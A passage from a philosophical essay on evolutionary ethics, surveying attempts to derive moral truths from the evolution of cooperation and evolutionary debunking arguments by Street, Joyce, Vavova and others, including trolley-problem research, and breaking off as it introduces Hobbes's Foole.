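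### Moore's open question

Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), argued that nobody can define "good" in terms of the properties that science studies. Suppose "good" meant "helpful to cooperation". Asking whether something helpful to cooperation is good would then be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Yet people who understand all the words can wonder whether it is good for a gang of kidnappers to cooperate smoothly. The question is open, so the two expressions do not mean the same thing.

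This is a good argument against definitions of "good", but Moore also took it to show that goodness is not a natural property at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that he did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property. In 1700 people knew what "water" meant without knowing that water was H₂O, which chemists later discovered. Goodness could similarly turn out to be some natural property even though no dictionary defines it that way, but anyone who claims to have found that property must offer evidence.

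Such a discovery would not refute Hume. "There is water in the glass" logically entails "There is H₂O in the glass" only if one adds the chemists' discovery as a premise. A moral realist who identifies goodness with a natural property can therefore accept Russell's theorem and use that identity as the premise that connects natural facts to moral claims.

### Spencer and Richards

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer's bridge premise was that more evolved conduct is better. *Evolutionary Ethics* (Ruse, 1986) describes how Spencer saw evolution as a progression from the amoeba to humanity and inferred that people should help it along. He also expected conduct to become more peaceful and cooperative as it evolved, which made the premise more attractive. Ruse objects that evolution branches in every direction, with no species at the top. The bacteria that cause gonorrhoea are thriving while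 the great apes are close to extinction, and nobody infers that the bacteria are superior. Even a real trend would not justify the premise. If biologists found that animals had become steadily better at deceiving each other, people would have no more reason to lie than before.

Felis (2009), in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, starts from biological fitness instead of progress. He treats whatever benefits an organism's fitness as intrinsically valuable to that organism, and relies on cultural selection to extend what each person values to all other people. But biologists measure fitness in offspring and other relatives. A couple who happily decide not to have children may lower their fitness, but it is hard to believe that this alone makes their lives worse.

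The historian of science Robert Richards made a more careful attempt in 1986. In *Justification Through Biological Faith*, his reply to critics, he asks readers to grant that selection between families and groups gave people a concern for the welfare of their community. He then offers two arguments. The first is that people have evolved to follow a rule of practical reasoning that takes them from "this act enhances the community good" to "I ought to do it". Someone who sees a child drowning and concludes that she ought to help is applying this rule, just as she applies a rule of logic when she reasons from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Richards thinks neither inference is a fallacy.

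Turning a bridge premise into a rule of inference doesn't make it easier to justify. Under different moral standards, the rule could lead from a true premise to a false conclusion, so it isn't a rule of logic in Russell's sense. Richards replies that philosophers defend logic by showing that its rules permit the inferences people already regard as sound, and that he can defend the rule of altruism similarly. The comparison is fair, but it gives evolution a smaller role than he wants. People's confidence that they should save the child supports the rule, and they had that confidence before they knew anything about selection.

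Richards's second argument is for people who doubt the rule of altruism. It uses a more general bridge premise, that something fundamentally of a certain kind ought to act accordingly. Richards argues that human beings have evolved to be moral, so they ought to act morally. The premise sounds natural when "ought" expresses an expectation, as in "a sports car ought to reach 150 miles an hour", but a car that fails to do so has done nothing wrong.

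The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected that selection has also given people murderous impulses. Richards answers that different selection pressures produced those impulses, and that altruistic motives, informed by beliefs about what helps the community, cannot produce immoral acts. This reply distinguishes the two kinds of motive but does not show why people ought to act on one and resist the other. Richards's argument relies on the word "fundamentally" to justify that choice, but biology does not establish which of our evolved motives are fundamental.

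Even if the argument worked, it would not establish an absolute morality. Richards imagines an Inca priest who sacrifices a virgin every year for the sake of the community. He considers the priest a good man because his motive and intentions are good. He also says that people on both sides of the abortion dispute can act morally, since culture determines who belongs to the community and what counts as its welfare. His theory therefore specifies what people should care about, but not whether the priest should perform the sacrifice.

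### Ruse and Curry

Michael Ruse agrees with Hume that no facts about evolution entail a duty. But he thinks evolution explains why people believe in objective duties, so we don't need to suppose that those duties exist. During the First World War, he says, bereaved parents used Ouija boards and received comforting messages that seemed to come from their dead sons. Once we understand how grief and hope produced the messages, we don't need to ask what justified the reassurances. Similarly, Ruse thinks selection made people cooperate by giving them a sense of duty, which works because it feels like more than a preference.

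His bridge premise is that a belief neither needs nor has a justification once evolution has explained it without assuming it is true. To support this, he compares a world in which God wants people to look after the sick with one in which God doesn't care. People would evolve the same beliefs in both worlds, so the divine command would be redundant. Whether such an explanation discredits a belief is a separate dispute. Even if it does, it would follow that nobody has an objective duty, which contradicts step 5.

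Ruse does not expect people to abandon morality, because moral feelings are part of human nature and someone who constantly defied them would suffer inner conflict. In a later essay for The New Atlantis, he wrote that evolutionary ethics is not "objective in any absolute or transcendent sense" but that this doesn't mean anything goes.

Ruse also gives a reason to doubt that cooperation requires morality as we know it. He imagines beings who hate each other and believe they ought to. They might still cooperate warily, because each would know what the others would otherwise do to him, and they might even grant each other liberty. Ruse says their rules would be expedient rather than moral, so two societies could both manage to cooperate though only one had anything we would recognise as morality.

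Oliver Scott Curry, whose evidence on cooperation in 60 societies supports step 1, thinks the naturalistic fallacy is no threat to his theory. *Morality as Natural History* (Curry 2004) distinguishes eight arguments that go by that name and rejects all of them as objections. Curry says he is explaining what moral values are, much as someone might claim that they are thoughts in the mind of God, and is not deriving instructions from biology. On his theory, a value is a goal that some adaptation pursues, and moral values are the goals that serve the common good. He is therefore claiming only that good goals happen to be natural, not that whatever is natural is good.

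This answers the charge that Curry confuses the natural with the good. But evolution has also given people a desire for status and revenge, so he must already be using the common good as his standard, which he takes from Hume, when he sorts moral goals from the rest. The standard is a reasonable way to identify which goals people call moral, and a scientist has to identify a subject before studying it. But a man who wants both revenge and peace can't use it to decide which desire he should act on. Curry calls his theory of value subjectivist, so it can give this man only a hypothetical ought, based on desires he already has.

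### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, defend the most developed version of the idea that evolution supports moral truth. Their bridge premise is that moral facts are facts about what makes cooperation work. They accept that the discovery that water is H₂O shows how such a claim could be true without being obvious, but they think the comparison misleads in other ways, since norms do not consist of facts about cooperation as water consists of H₂O. They also don't expect to match norms to problems of cooperation one by one, because a single norm bears on many different choices. On their view, a moral rule is true if it belongs to one of the best available sets of norms for a group, meaning a set that would help to produce large and stable gains from cooperation if people adopted it. The gains must also be "appropriately distributed",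 or people will stop cooperating.

These facts do not depend on opinion. Villagers who are convinced that blood feuds keep the peace are wrong, because feuds destroy trust and kill potential partners. People can learn such facts in ordinary ways, by noticing how their acts make others feel or by comparing their lives with those of neighbours who follow different norms. Groups with better norms may also prosper and spread those norms. Sterelny and Fraser think these processes have made some moral beliefs roughly reliable.

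Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thinking to ancient astronomy. People who believed that the sun went round the earth could still navigate by the stars and predict the seasons, because they tracked real patterns in the sky. Belief in witchcraft tracked nothing real, and burning witches never prevented a crop failure. Moral belief is closer to the astronomy, they argue, though they admit that it contains plenty of superstition and self-serving propaganda. Moral norms also signal loyalty and coordinate behaviour, and a norm can do both without being true. In a community where men and women are not supposed to speak to each other, someone who ignores the rule seems strange and unpredictable, so people have a reason to conform even if the rule makes cooperation worse.

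One reason to call these facts about cooperation moral facts is their role in explanation. *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* (Millum, 2008) describes realists who argue that moral facts must be real because the best explanations of certain phenomena require them. In Sterelny and Fraser's example, crowds no longer gather to enjoy executions partly because people accepted that cruelty is wrong, and people accepted this because it is true. They conjecture that our moral response to cruelty would have been different if cooperation had depended on public support for cruel punishment.

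A sceptic can accept nearly all of this history. She can agree that cruelty damages cooperation, and that this damage helped turn people against cruelty, without agreeing that it is what makes cruelty wrong. The historical explanation works equally well whether or not it is. Choosing between these views requires judging whether facts about cooperation are enough like moral facts, as people ordinarily think of them, to be called moral facts. Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial match. They allow that if people consider it essential to morality that it gives everyone an overriding reason to act, whatever their preferences, then there may strictly be no moral facts, only facts rather like them.

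Philip Kitcher also judges norms by how well they work, but he puts less weight on moral truth. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a social technology. On his account, our ancestors cared about each other, but not reliably enough to prevent constant trouble, so they invented rules to make up for the failures. In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, he distinguishes following such rules from mere "nice behavior". Moral progress means that the rules do their job better, which doesn't require them to get closer to a moral truth. Kitcher can therefore call some norms better than others without first settling what moral facts are, but he still has to say what the job is and who decides when a rule has done it well.

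### A stable caste system

Some norms hold a group together by oppressing part of it. A hypothetical group of 100 people could live without cooperating, share the gains from cooperation equally, or adopt a caste system in which 10 of them do the worst work for little reward. The payoffs below are invented.

| | Each of 90 upper-caste members | Each of 10 lower-caste members | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
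| **No cooperation** | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| **Equal shares** | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| **Caste system** | 2.2 | 1.1 | 209 |

The caste system produces the largest total. It can also be stable, since members of the lower caste would get even less if they stopped cooperating, and the upper caste doesn't want to change anything. If any distribution that keeps people cooperating is appropriate, then the caste system's distribution is appropriate, and the rule that the 10 should obey the 90 may be a moral truth.

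Sterelny and Fraser would resist this result. They describe norms that persist because of imbalances of power as "levers for exploitation and injustice", and they suspect that moral thinking tracked cooperation better among egalitarian foragers than in the first states. They also say true norms must be fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive to cooperate. But the lower caste already has an incentive, because its alternative is so bad. If "fair" requires more than that, the theory needs a standard of fairness that doesn't come from facts about stable cooperation. And "almost everyone" could exclude the people who are too few or too weak to disrupt the arrangement.

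They could reply that real oppression is wasteful. Rulers have to pay for guards, and talented people spend their lives on menial work. This is often true, and it can change the verdict. Suppose these losses reduce each upper-caste payoff from 2.2 to 2.05. The caste system now produces 195.5 in total, less than equal shares, so the theory implies that its norm is false. But this result depends on the size of the losses, and most people who object to caste would object just as strongly if it were efficient. The 90 are also still better off than they would be with equal shares, so the theory gives them no self-interested reason to abandon the norm.

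Cruelty raises a similar difficulty. Sterelny and Fraser expect most good sets of norms to include a ban on cruelty. In a footnote, though, they accept that such a set might also include a norm of taking pleasure in the pain of others, if it encouraged people to punish bullies and free riders. This is consistent with their view, but it makes the wrongness of enjoying someone's agony depend on whether the enjoyment helps to keep order.

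### Why should a function bind anyone?

Even if these problems could be solved, and the norms that best perform morality's function were also norms that nearly everyone would call just, a person could still ask why she should care about that function. The human taste for sugar probably evolved because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but someone who puts sweetener in her coffee does nothing wrong by satisfying the taste without serving its function. We can learn from a trait's function whether it is working properly, but not whether its owner should want it to.

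Morality may be a special case because people can learn its function and approve of it. Sterelny and Fraser contrast it with religion, which in their view promotes cooperation only as long as believers don't see this as its purpose. Someone who learns that promise-keeping makes trade and friendship possible may become more willing to keep her promises. But her reason is that she wants trade and friendship. The fact that promise-keeping evolved to serve them adds nothing, since she would have the same reason if it had become common by accident.

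Sterelny and Fraser accept much of this. They call moral thinking "a version of prudence" and say that people are moral because it has been in most people's interests most of the time. But people don't recalculate those interests before every act. Sterelny and Fraser use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word "ballistic" to describe moral commitment, meaning that, like a projectile after launch, it stays on course even when changing direction would serve the person's interests better. They think that if objective moral authority is anything, it is this kind of commitment.

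Evolution can plausibly explain why an honest man returns a lost wallet without calculating, even when nobody is watching, but this doesn't show that he has a reason to return it. A woman with a phobia of spiders also reacts without calculating, and she may reasonably hope to be cured. If the honest man came to see his scruples the same way, the difficulty of shaking them off would not show that he was mistaken. Sterelny and Fraser say that they are neither explaining what moral authority is nor explaining it away.

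A hypothetical ought remains. People who want the benefits of living among others who cooperate ought to support the norms that make cooperation possible. This applies widely, because almost everyone wants some of those benefits. We can also use it to correct people who are sincerely mistaken. For example, villagers who want safety and believe in blood feuds have a reason to give up the feuds, even if they don't know it, and an outsider with better evidence can tell them so.

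It does not apply to a ruler secure enough to take what he wants, and it gives the upper caste no reason to share equally. It may also give people without power no reason to follow a norm they can break in secret. A shopkeeper who wants to live in an honest town has a reason to support laws against false weights and to teach her children not to cheat. But if she can give short measure without anyone finding out, she gets both the benefits of the honest town and the extra money. Wanting the norm to exist gives her a reason to help maintain it, but her secret cheating may do it no noticeable harm.

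## Does an evolutionary origin count against moral beliefs?

Supporters of the five-step argument treat the evolution of cooperation as evidence for morality, but a sceptic can use it as evidence against moral beliefs. Suppose people believe they ought to return favours because ancestors who believed this had more surviving children. The belief would have helped those ancestors just as much if it were false, because the benefit came from returning the favours. An evolutionary debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because selection would have produced it whether or not it was true.

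A sceptic cannot discredit moral beliefs just by showing that they were useful. Eyesight also evolved because it was useful, but it was useful because it showed our ancestors where things like cliffs really were. Its evolutionary origin is therefore no reason to distrust it. The dispute is about whether moral beliefs also helped people by being true, or in some other way.

### Street's dilemma

Street gives the best-known version of the argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against moral realism and, more broadly, against the view that some things are valuable, or are reasons to act, independently of all our attitudes.

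Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Most people think they have a reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who treat them well. They could have thought the opposite, but creatures who saw danger as a reason to jump off cliffs, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. She thinks selection shaped simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that considered human judgements grew out of these rather than being inherited themselves. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing another man's children.

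Her second premise is that realists must either deny or accept that these selective pressures were related to the truth about value. She argues that either answer is a problem for realists.

If realists deny any relation between moral truth and the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values, then forming those values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck. Most of our values would then probably be mistaken, which Street finds too far-fetched to accept. Realists may answer that people have also shaped their values all along by reasoning about them. Street replies that people can assess some of their values only in light of others. If all the original values came from a process unrelated to the truth, so did the ones people used to correct the rest.

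Realists who accept a relation between evolutionary influences and independent truths about value have to say that our ancestors did better because they grasped those truths. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that, as a scientific hypothesis, it is worse than her adaptive link account. On her account, a value works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It connects a situation, such as receiving help, to a response that tends to be advantageous, such as helping in return. This explains the same beliefs without assuming any independent truths about value. It also makes clear how the beliefs helped, whereas the tracking account leaves unclear why failing to notice a moral truth would be dangerous in the way that failing to notice a predator is. And it explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's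 own group. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't say that it evolved because our ancestors grasped a truth.

Street concludes that realism is false, but she thinks things can still matter and that their value depends on our attitudes. On one view of this kind, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge so in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting her principles and her particular judgements until they agree. Evolution then poses no puzzle, because there are no independent facts about value that our values could fail to match. But there is also no absolute morality, since someone with different enough attitudes would have different reasons.

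Realists who identify moral facts with facts about cooperation, as Sterelny and Fraser do, are better placed to resist the evolutionary challenge, because creatures who live by cooperating benefit from knowing what supports it. David Copp's similar theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grounds moral truths in the codes that would enable societies to meet basic needs such as internal peace. Selection would tend to push people's moral beliefs towards such codes. Street replies that Copp relied on his own evolved intuitions to choose this theory, so it is no surprise that it fits what people evolved to believe. She is challenging the bridge premise from facts about cooperation to moral facts, not people's ability to learn which norms help them cooperate. Naturalists already lacked an argument for that premise.

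Street's evolutionary premise is also open to doubt. Cofnas points out that if men had evolved a lion-like urge to kill their stepchildren, the mothers, the biological fathers and the children would all have objected. People might have concluded that men should control the urge. There is some evidence that male chimpanzees kill infants to make the mothers sexually receptive, so early humans may have inherited such a tendency, yet no society tolerates acting on it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises further doubts about the hypotheses that leading debunkers use. But these doubts don't much help anyone who accepts step 1, because step 1 also says that moral norms have an evolutionary origin.

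### Joyce's pill

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A man who believes this discovers that someone once slipped him the pill. The discovery doesn't show that his belief is false, and in fact the belief is true. But he should stop relying on it until he finds evidence for it.

Joyce thinks natural selection has done something similar to all of us by giving us an innate moral sense. Evolution explains why people have concepts such as guilt and fairness, and psychology and social history explain how people apply them. Moral truths would add nothing to this explanation, just as real witches would add nothing to an explanation of why people believed in witches. Joyce concludes that "we have no grounds one way or the other for maintaining these beliefs" (quoted in *Evolution, naturalism,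 and the worthwhile*, 2011).

Street and Joyce draw different conclusions from similar accounts of how moral beliefs evolved. Street thinks that many of our moral beliefs are justified, so she rejects the idea that they describe facts that don't depend on our attitudes. Joyce keeps the view that moral beliefs are about requirements whose authority doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and he concludes that no moral belief is justified.

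*Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* replies that even if the moral sense is an adaptation, developed moralities such as Aristotle's can put it to new uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that, whatever first led our ancestors to think about fairness, people today can give reasons why a voting law that discriminates by race is unfair. A debunker will ask whether those reasons come from the same moral sense. Joyce has since argued separately that moral intuitions are unreliable, but Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, finds Joyce's grounds unpersuasive.

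Street's and Joyce's arguments give no reason to doubt that cooperation is in people's interest, since people can check the payoffs without relying on their moral sense. The arguments therefore don't undermine the hypothetical ought that rests on those payoffs. They do threaten the categorical ought in step 5, at least if the evidence for it is that people feel bound to cooperate regardless of what they want.

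### Can realists assume a moral truth?

Some realists accept that selection shaped moral beliefs without tracking moral truths, but still think the beliefs are largely accurate because a third factor connects them to the truths. David Enoch gives this kind of answer to the problem he sets out in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, notes that his reply assumes that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Selection gave people beliefs that promote survival, so if survival is good, those beliefs will tend to recommend good things. For example, parents believe they should feed their children because that belief kept children alive, and the belief is true because it is good for children to live.

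Erik Wielenberg bases his argument on rights instead of survival. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, his third factor is a set of evolved cognitive faculties, including reason. He says it is widely agreed that if rights exist, any being with certain cognitive faculties has them. If a being also needs those faculties to believe it has rights, then any being that believes this is correct, provided that rights exist.

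Both replies assume a moral truth, and Street calls such assumptions "trivially question-begging". The man who took Joyce's pill could likewise reason that Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, so luckily the pill gave him a true belief.

Vavova agrees that something is suspicious about these replies, but she thinks Street's demand for independent evidence goes too far. We can check our eyes against our ears, but we can't check all our senses without relying on at least one of them. If we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we also lose our evidence for evolution. So if moral beliefs were unjustified merely because nobody can support them without relying on other moral beliefs, nearly all beliefs would be unjustified, for a reason unrelated to evolution.

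Evolutionary evidence counts against moral beliefs only if it does more than raise a possible doubt. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) imagines two people who question your belief that a wall is green. A sceptic says that all your senses might be deceiving you. An optometrist says that, according to her tests, you are blue-green colour-blind. You may be able to dismiss the sceptic, but the optometrist has given you evidence of a mistake. To provide similar evidence, a debunker must show that the moral beliefs selection favoured differ from the true ones. That is difficult if she has set aside every view about which moral beliefs are true. The optometrist can test your colour vision because she knows what colours are on her cards. If the debunker assumes that some moral beliefs are true, such as that pain is bad and that parents should care for their children, the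 beliefs that selection favoured seem fairly accurate.

The debunker can reply that the man in Joyce's example doesn't need to know who won at Waterloo to see that a pill is an unreliable source of beliefs about history. This seems right, so Vavova has not entirely removed the worry. But the man can look up the battle in a library, whereas our moral sense helped shape every record we have of moral truths. A realist who is already confident that survival is good can use Enoch's reply to show that her views are consistent. But the reply won't help her persuade someone who has no moral beliefs and wants a reason to adopt some, which is what an argument from first principles is supposed to do.

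Enoch's assumption is also too general to show which evolved beliefs are true. Hostility to outsiders may have helped our ancestors survive as much as caring for children did. A realist needs further moral judgements to accept one and reject the other, and those judgements are open to the same challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that on these accounts the match between belief and truth is ultimately an accident, and it is doubtful whether an accidentally true belief counts as knowledge.

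### The comparison with mathematics

Few people think evolution discredits arithmetic, even though natural selection didn't favour our ancestors for knowing about prime numbers. Joyce's explanation is that simple arithmetic was useful because it was true. If two lions enter a cave and one comes out, someone who thinks two minus one is zero may walk in and be killed by the other.

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane replied in 2012 that the fact that matters to the person outside the cave is about lions. One lion would still be inside even if numbers did not exist. Arithmetical beliefs could therefore have been useful without any truths about numbers, just as moral beliefs could have been useful without any truths about duties. If the debunking argument refutes moral realism, it seems to refute realism about mathematics as well.

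Cofnas still sees a difference between moral beliefs and beliefs about physics or numbers. Time, space and gravity interact with each other, so we can confirm that they exist in several independent ways. If physics can't do without numbers, our evidence for physics is also evidence for numbers. Otherwise, we may have no reason to believe in them. Nothing in physics depends on moral facts, so he thinks intuition is our only evidence for those.

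Clarke-Doane doesn't think the comparison with mathematics makes moral realism secure. In some geometries there is exactly one line through a given point parallel to another line, and in others there are none or many. A mathematician can accept that each geometry correctly describes its own kind of space, so nobody has to be wrong. If moral codes were like this, breaking a promise might be wrong by one standard and right by another, but someone who had made a promise would still have to decide whether to keep it. Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a similar contrast with science in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Two scientific communities may use different basic concepts and disagree only about which are more natural, but he denies that conclusions about what we should do work like that.

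### Reflection as an independent source

People can understand quantum field theory by using general abilities that evolved for other purposes. William FitzPatrick argues that people may have discovered moral truths in the same way. Someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong can point to the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. If these features do make trafficking wrong, she believes it is wrong because she has recognised what makes it so, and her belief need not be a direct product of natural selection.

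Street objects that an ability to grasp independent moral truths would be as specialised as the human eye, and so very unlikely to be a by-product of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the ability might just be critical reasoning applied to ideas about what people ought to do. It also notes that Street can dismiss such reasoning as contaminated only if she assumes that all our moral reasoning comes from evolved values. This is a good objection, because she gives six examples of judgements that selection might explain but, as Cofnas says, does not show that every other moral belief comes from them.

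FitzPatrick has established that independent moral knowledge is possible, but he still needs evidence that anyone has it. Experiments can't provide that evidence as they do in physics, because no experiment could show that trafficking is wrong. Cofnas therefore appeals to simplicity. If known causes could plausibly have produced a belief, he says, we shouldn't explain it by a radically different kind of fact that we can't verify independently. Scientists haven't settled what causes near-death visions, for instance, but hallucination is a plausible enough explanation to undermine them as evidence of an afterlife. FitzPatrick objects that we have no reason to prefer the simpler explanation unless the world is simple in that respect, which is what realists dispute. Cofnas replies that whoever adds a new kind of fact has to justify it. His argument applies only to realists who think that moral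 facts are not natural facts, so it doesn't affect Sterelny and Fraser.

Michael Huemer argues that societies with very different traditions have converged on liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people have come to recognise those values as correct. Cofnas explains the convergence without moral truths. He argues that many people benefit personally from liberal rules, and that people find it easier to empathise with others as societies grow richer and less violent. The convergence fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is correct.

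### Trolleys and brain scans

Some philosophers use evolution to discredit only part of morality. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use it against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. They want to keep utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall.

Their best-known evidence comes from two imaginary cases. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, a bystander can flip a switch to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, he can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the man, although both acts kill one person and save five.

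In 2001 Greene and colleagues published a study in which two groups of nine people judged 60 dilemmas while in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge case, some were "impersonal", like the switch, and some had nothing to do with morality. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion and less in areas associated with working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Greene came to think that deontological judgements come mostly from automatic emotions and utilitarian ones from deliberate reasoning. In 2005 Singer argued that evolution explains the difference, because our ancestors could kill each other with their hands but not by throwing a switch, so we evolved an emotional response only to the first kind of killing. He thinks it can't matter morally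 whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. The argument depends on the premise that the difference between pushing a man and flipping a switch is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral intuition. An emotional response can be accurate, so finding emotion in the scans doesn't show that a judgement is wrong. An evolutionary origin doesn't show this either, since the belief that five deaths are worse than one presumably has one too. Berker also argued that the line between personal and impersonal harms doesn't match the line between deontological and utilitarian judgements.

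Greene later accepted that science needs help from a moral premise, but said it can be one that hardly anyone disputes. If researchers found that judges gave longer sentences to black defendants for the same crimes, few people would demand proof that race is irrelevant. This reply is fair in general, but the footbridge case is less clear. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save the others even if the side track were empty. Many deontologists think this difference matters a great deal.

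Later research has weakened the contrast between emotion and reason. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times in 2009 and found that the delay came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found in 2019 that most people who chose the utilitarian answer after reflection had already chosen it when they had to answer fast. Guy Kahane and colleagues found in 2015 that people willing to sacrifice one person for several did not show more impartial concern for others in different situations. The basic pattern of answers has held up much better. A 2022 study of 45 countries again found that people are less willing to sacrifice someone when it takes physical force. So there is good evidence that physical force affects people's judgements, but little evidence that those who ignore it reason better.

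### Does universal benevolence survive?

In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer gave another selective argument, one that doesn't depend on brain scans. They agree with Street that evolution discredits most common-sense morality, but exempt the principle of universal benevolence. As Cofnas states it, the principle says we have a reason to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings impartially. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had found it self-evident, but could not show that it was more rational than pursuing one's own good.

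De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose that we can trust an intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if careful thinkers have reached it independently, and if no process unrelated to the truth plausibly explains it. Egoism fails the last test, because selection favours creatures that look after themselves. They think universal benevolence passes, since an animal that cared as much about strangers as about its own young would leave few descendants. If they are right, step 4 of the five-step argument has a principle that comes from reason and extends moral concern to everyone.

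Kahane replied in 2014 that the principle requires us to promote what is good for everyone but doesn't specify what that is. The obvious answer is that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but natural selection explains that belief at least as easily as it explains favouring one's family. If evolution discredits one, it should discredit the other, which would leave us with a duty to maximise something we know nothing about. Wiegman and Dale (2024), in *The co-evolution of virtue and desert*, mention Jaquet's solution that pleasure might be valuable simply because people want it for its own sake, however they came to want it. But then its value depends on attitudes, which a realist can't accept.

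An earlier example of Kahane's raises a problem for anyone who reaches impartiality by extending narrower concerns. He imagines a man with a compulsion to count every blade of grass in his own back yard. Someone points out that his yard isn't special, so to be consistent he should count all the grass on earth. If he had no good reason to count the grass in his yard, consistency doesn't give him a reason to count the rest. Likewise, if our concern for relatives and partners is only a product of selection, extending it to strangers doesn't make it any better justified. Step 4 therefore needs a principle with some independent support.

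Cofnas argues that we can also explain belief in universal benevolence without assuming that it is true. On his account, empathy evolved because it led people to help relatives and partners, but it can spill over to foreigners and animals. People also adopt more inclusive moralities when they feel safe and prosperous. Late eighteenth-century Britain was unusually secure and increasingly rich, and trade gave its people an interest in the welfare of foreigners. Philosophers there noticed that their wider sympathies clashed with practices such as slavery, and tried to make their views consistent. Jeremy Bentham, who first stated the principle explicitly, asked why people treated animals so differently from humans. He could not draw the line at rationality, because a grown horse is more rational than a newborn baby, so he chose the ability to suffer, which fitted his sympathies.

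De Lazari-Radek and Singer consider the Golden Rule similar to universal benevolence, and they cite its presence in several religious traditions as evidence of independent agreement. Cofnas examines the texts and finds little resemblance. The rule is about how to treat other people, and it usually forbids treating them in ways one would dislike oneself. It doesn't require anyone to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings. Confucians explicitly rejected impartial concern. The ancient Chinese philosopher Mozi did teach something closer to universal benevolence, at least for human beings, but he based it on the impartiality of Heaven, which he regarded as something like a personal god.

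Cofnas's history is plausible, though he calls it only a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning an account of how known causes could have produced the belief. That is a low standard, since he admits that with a little imagination one can usually find such an explanation for any moral belief. His argument therefore relies mainly on simplicity, not on anything special about benevolence. But his history is enough to refute de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claim that no plausible explanation of this kind exists.

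### Desert and virtue

Wiegman and Dale direct a selective argument at two other values, virtue and desert. The philosopher Thomas Hurka begins with things that are good in themselves, such as pleasure and knowledge. He then adds virtue, which means loving what is good and hating what is bad, and desert, which means that virtuous people are happy and vicious people are not. We can see the appeal of desert by comparing two worlds with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Nearly everyone thinks the first world is better. Hurka notices that virtue and desert are both responses that match their objects, and he takes this shared structure as evidence that they are genuine values.

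Wiegman and Dale explain the match through indirect reciprocity. They draw on models by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, who found eight ways of assigning reputations that keep cooperation stable, in an earlier and smaller search than that of Peña and colleagues. Under all eight, people in good standing keep it by helping each other and refusing to help those in bad standing. People who follow such rules treat others according to their character without calculating the benefits. Some evidence suggests that people expect this treatment from an early age. In one experiment, ten-month-old babies looked longer when someone who had shared out strawberries unfairly received a reward, which suggests that it surprised them. Wiegman and Dale conclude that people would have these intuitions whether or not virtue and desert were good in themselves, so the intuitions are not good evidence that they are.

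This hypothesis is more specific than Street's and predicts which intuitions people should have. Wiegman and Dale acknowledge, however, that the models describe behaviour, while Hurka's evidence consists of intuitions about value. They expect researchers to fill this gap, since people would need quick, automatic judgements to follow such complicated rules in daily life.

They also say that their argument won't spread to the rest of morality, because they have made an empirical case only about virtue and desert. But the argument is hard to limit to those two. Animals that disliked injury and enjoyed food survived better. This explanation of why people value pleasure and avoid pain for their own sake is at least as good as the reputation models' explanation of desert. If that kind of origin undermines the intuition that desert matters in itself, it should also undermine the intuition that pleasure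 does. Keeping the intuition about pleasure while rejecting the one about desert requires a reason that doesn't come from evolution.

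## Does game theory make it rational to be moral?

According to step 2, cooperation is beneficial, so rational agents have reason to follow rules that sustain it. But a person can often benefit from other people's cooperation without giving anything back. Thomas Hobbes gave this objection to a character called the Foole in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. The Foole agrees that breaking a covenant, or binding promise, is unjust, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since everyone has to look after himself. For example, he asks why it would be against reason for an heir to kill the king and take the throne if he could do so safely.

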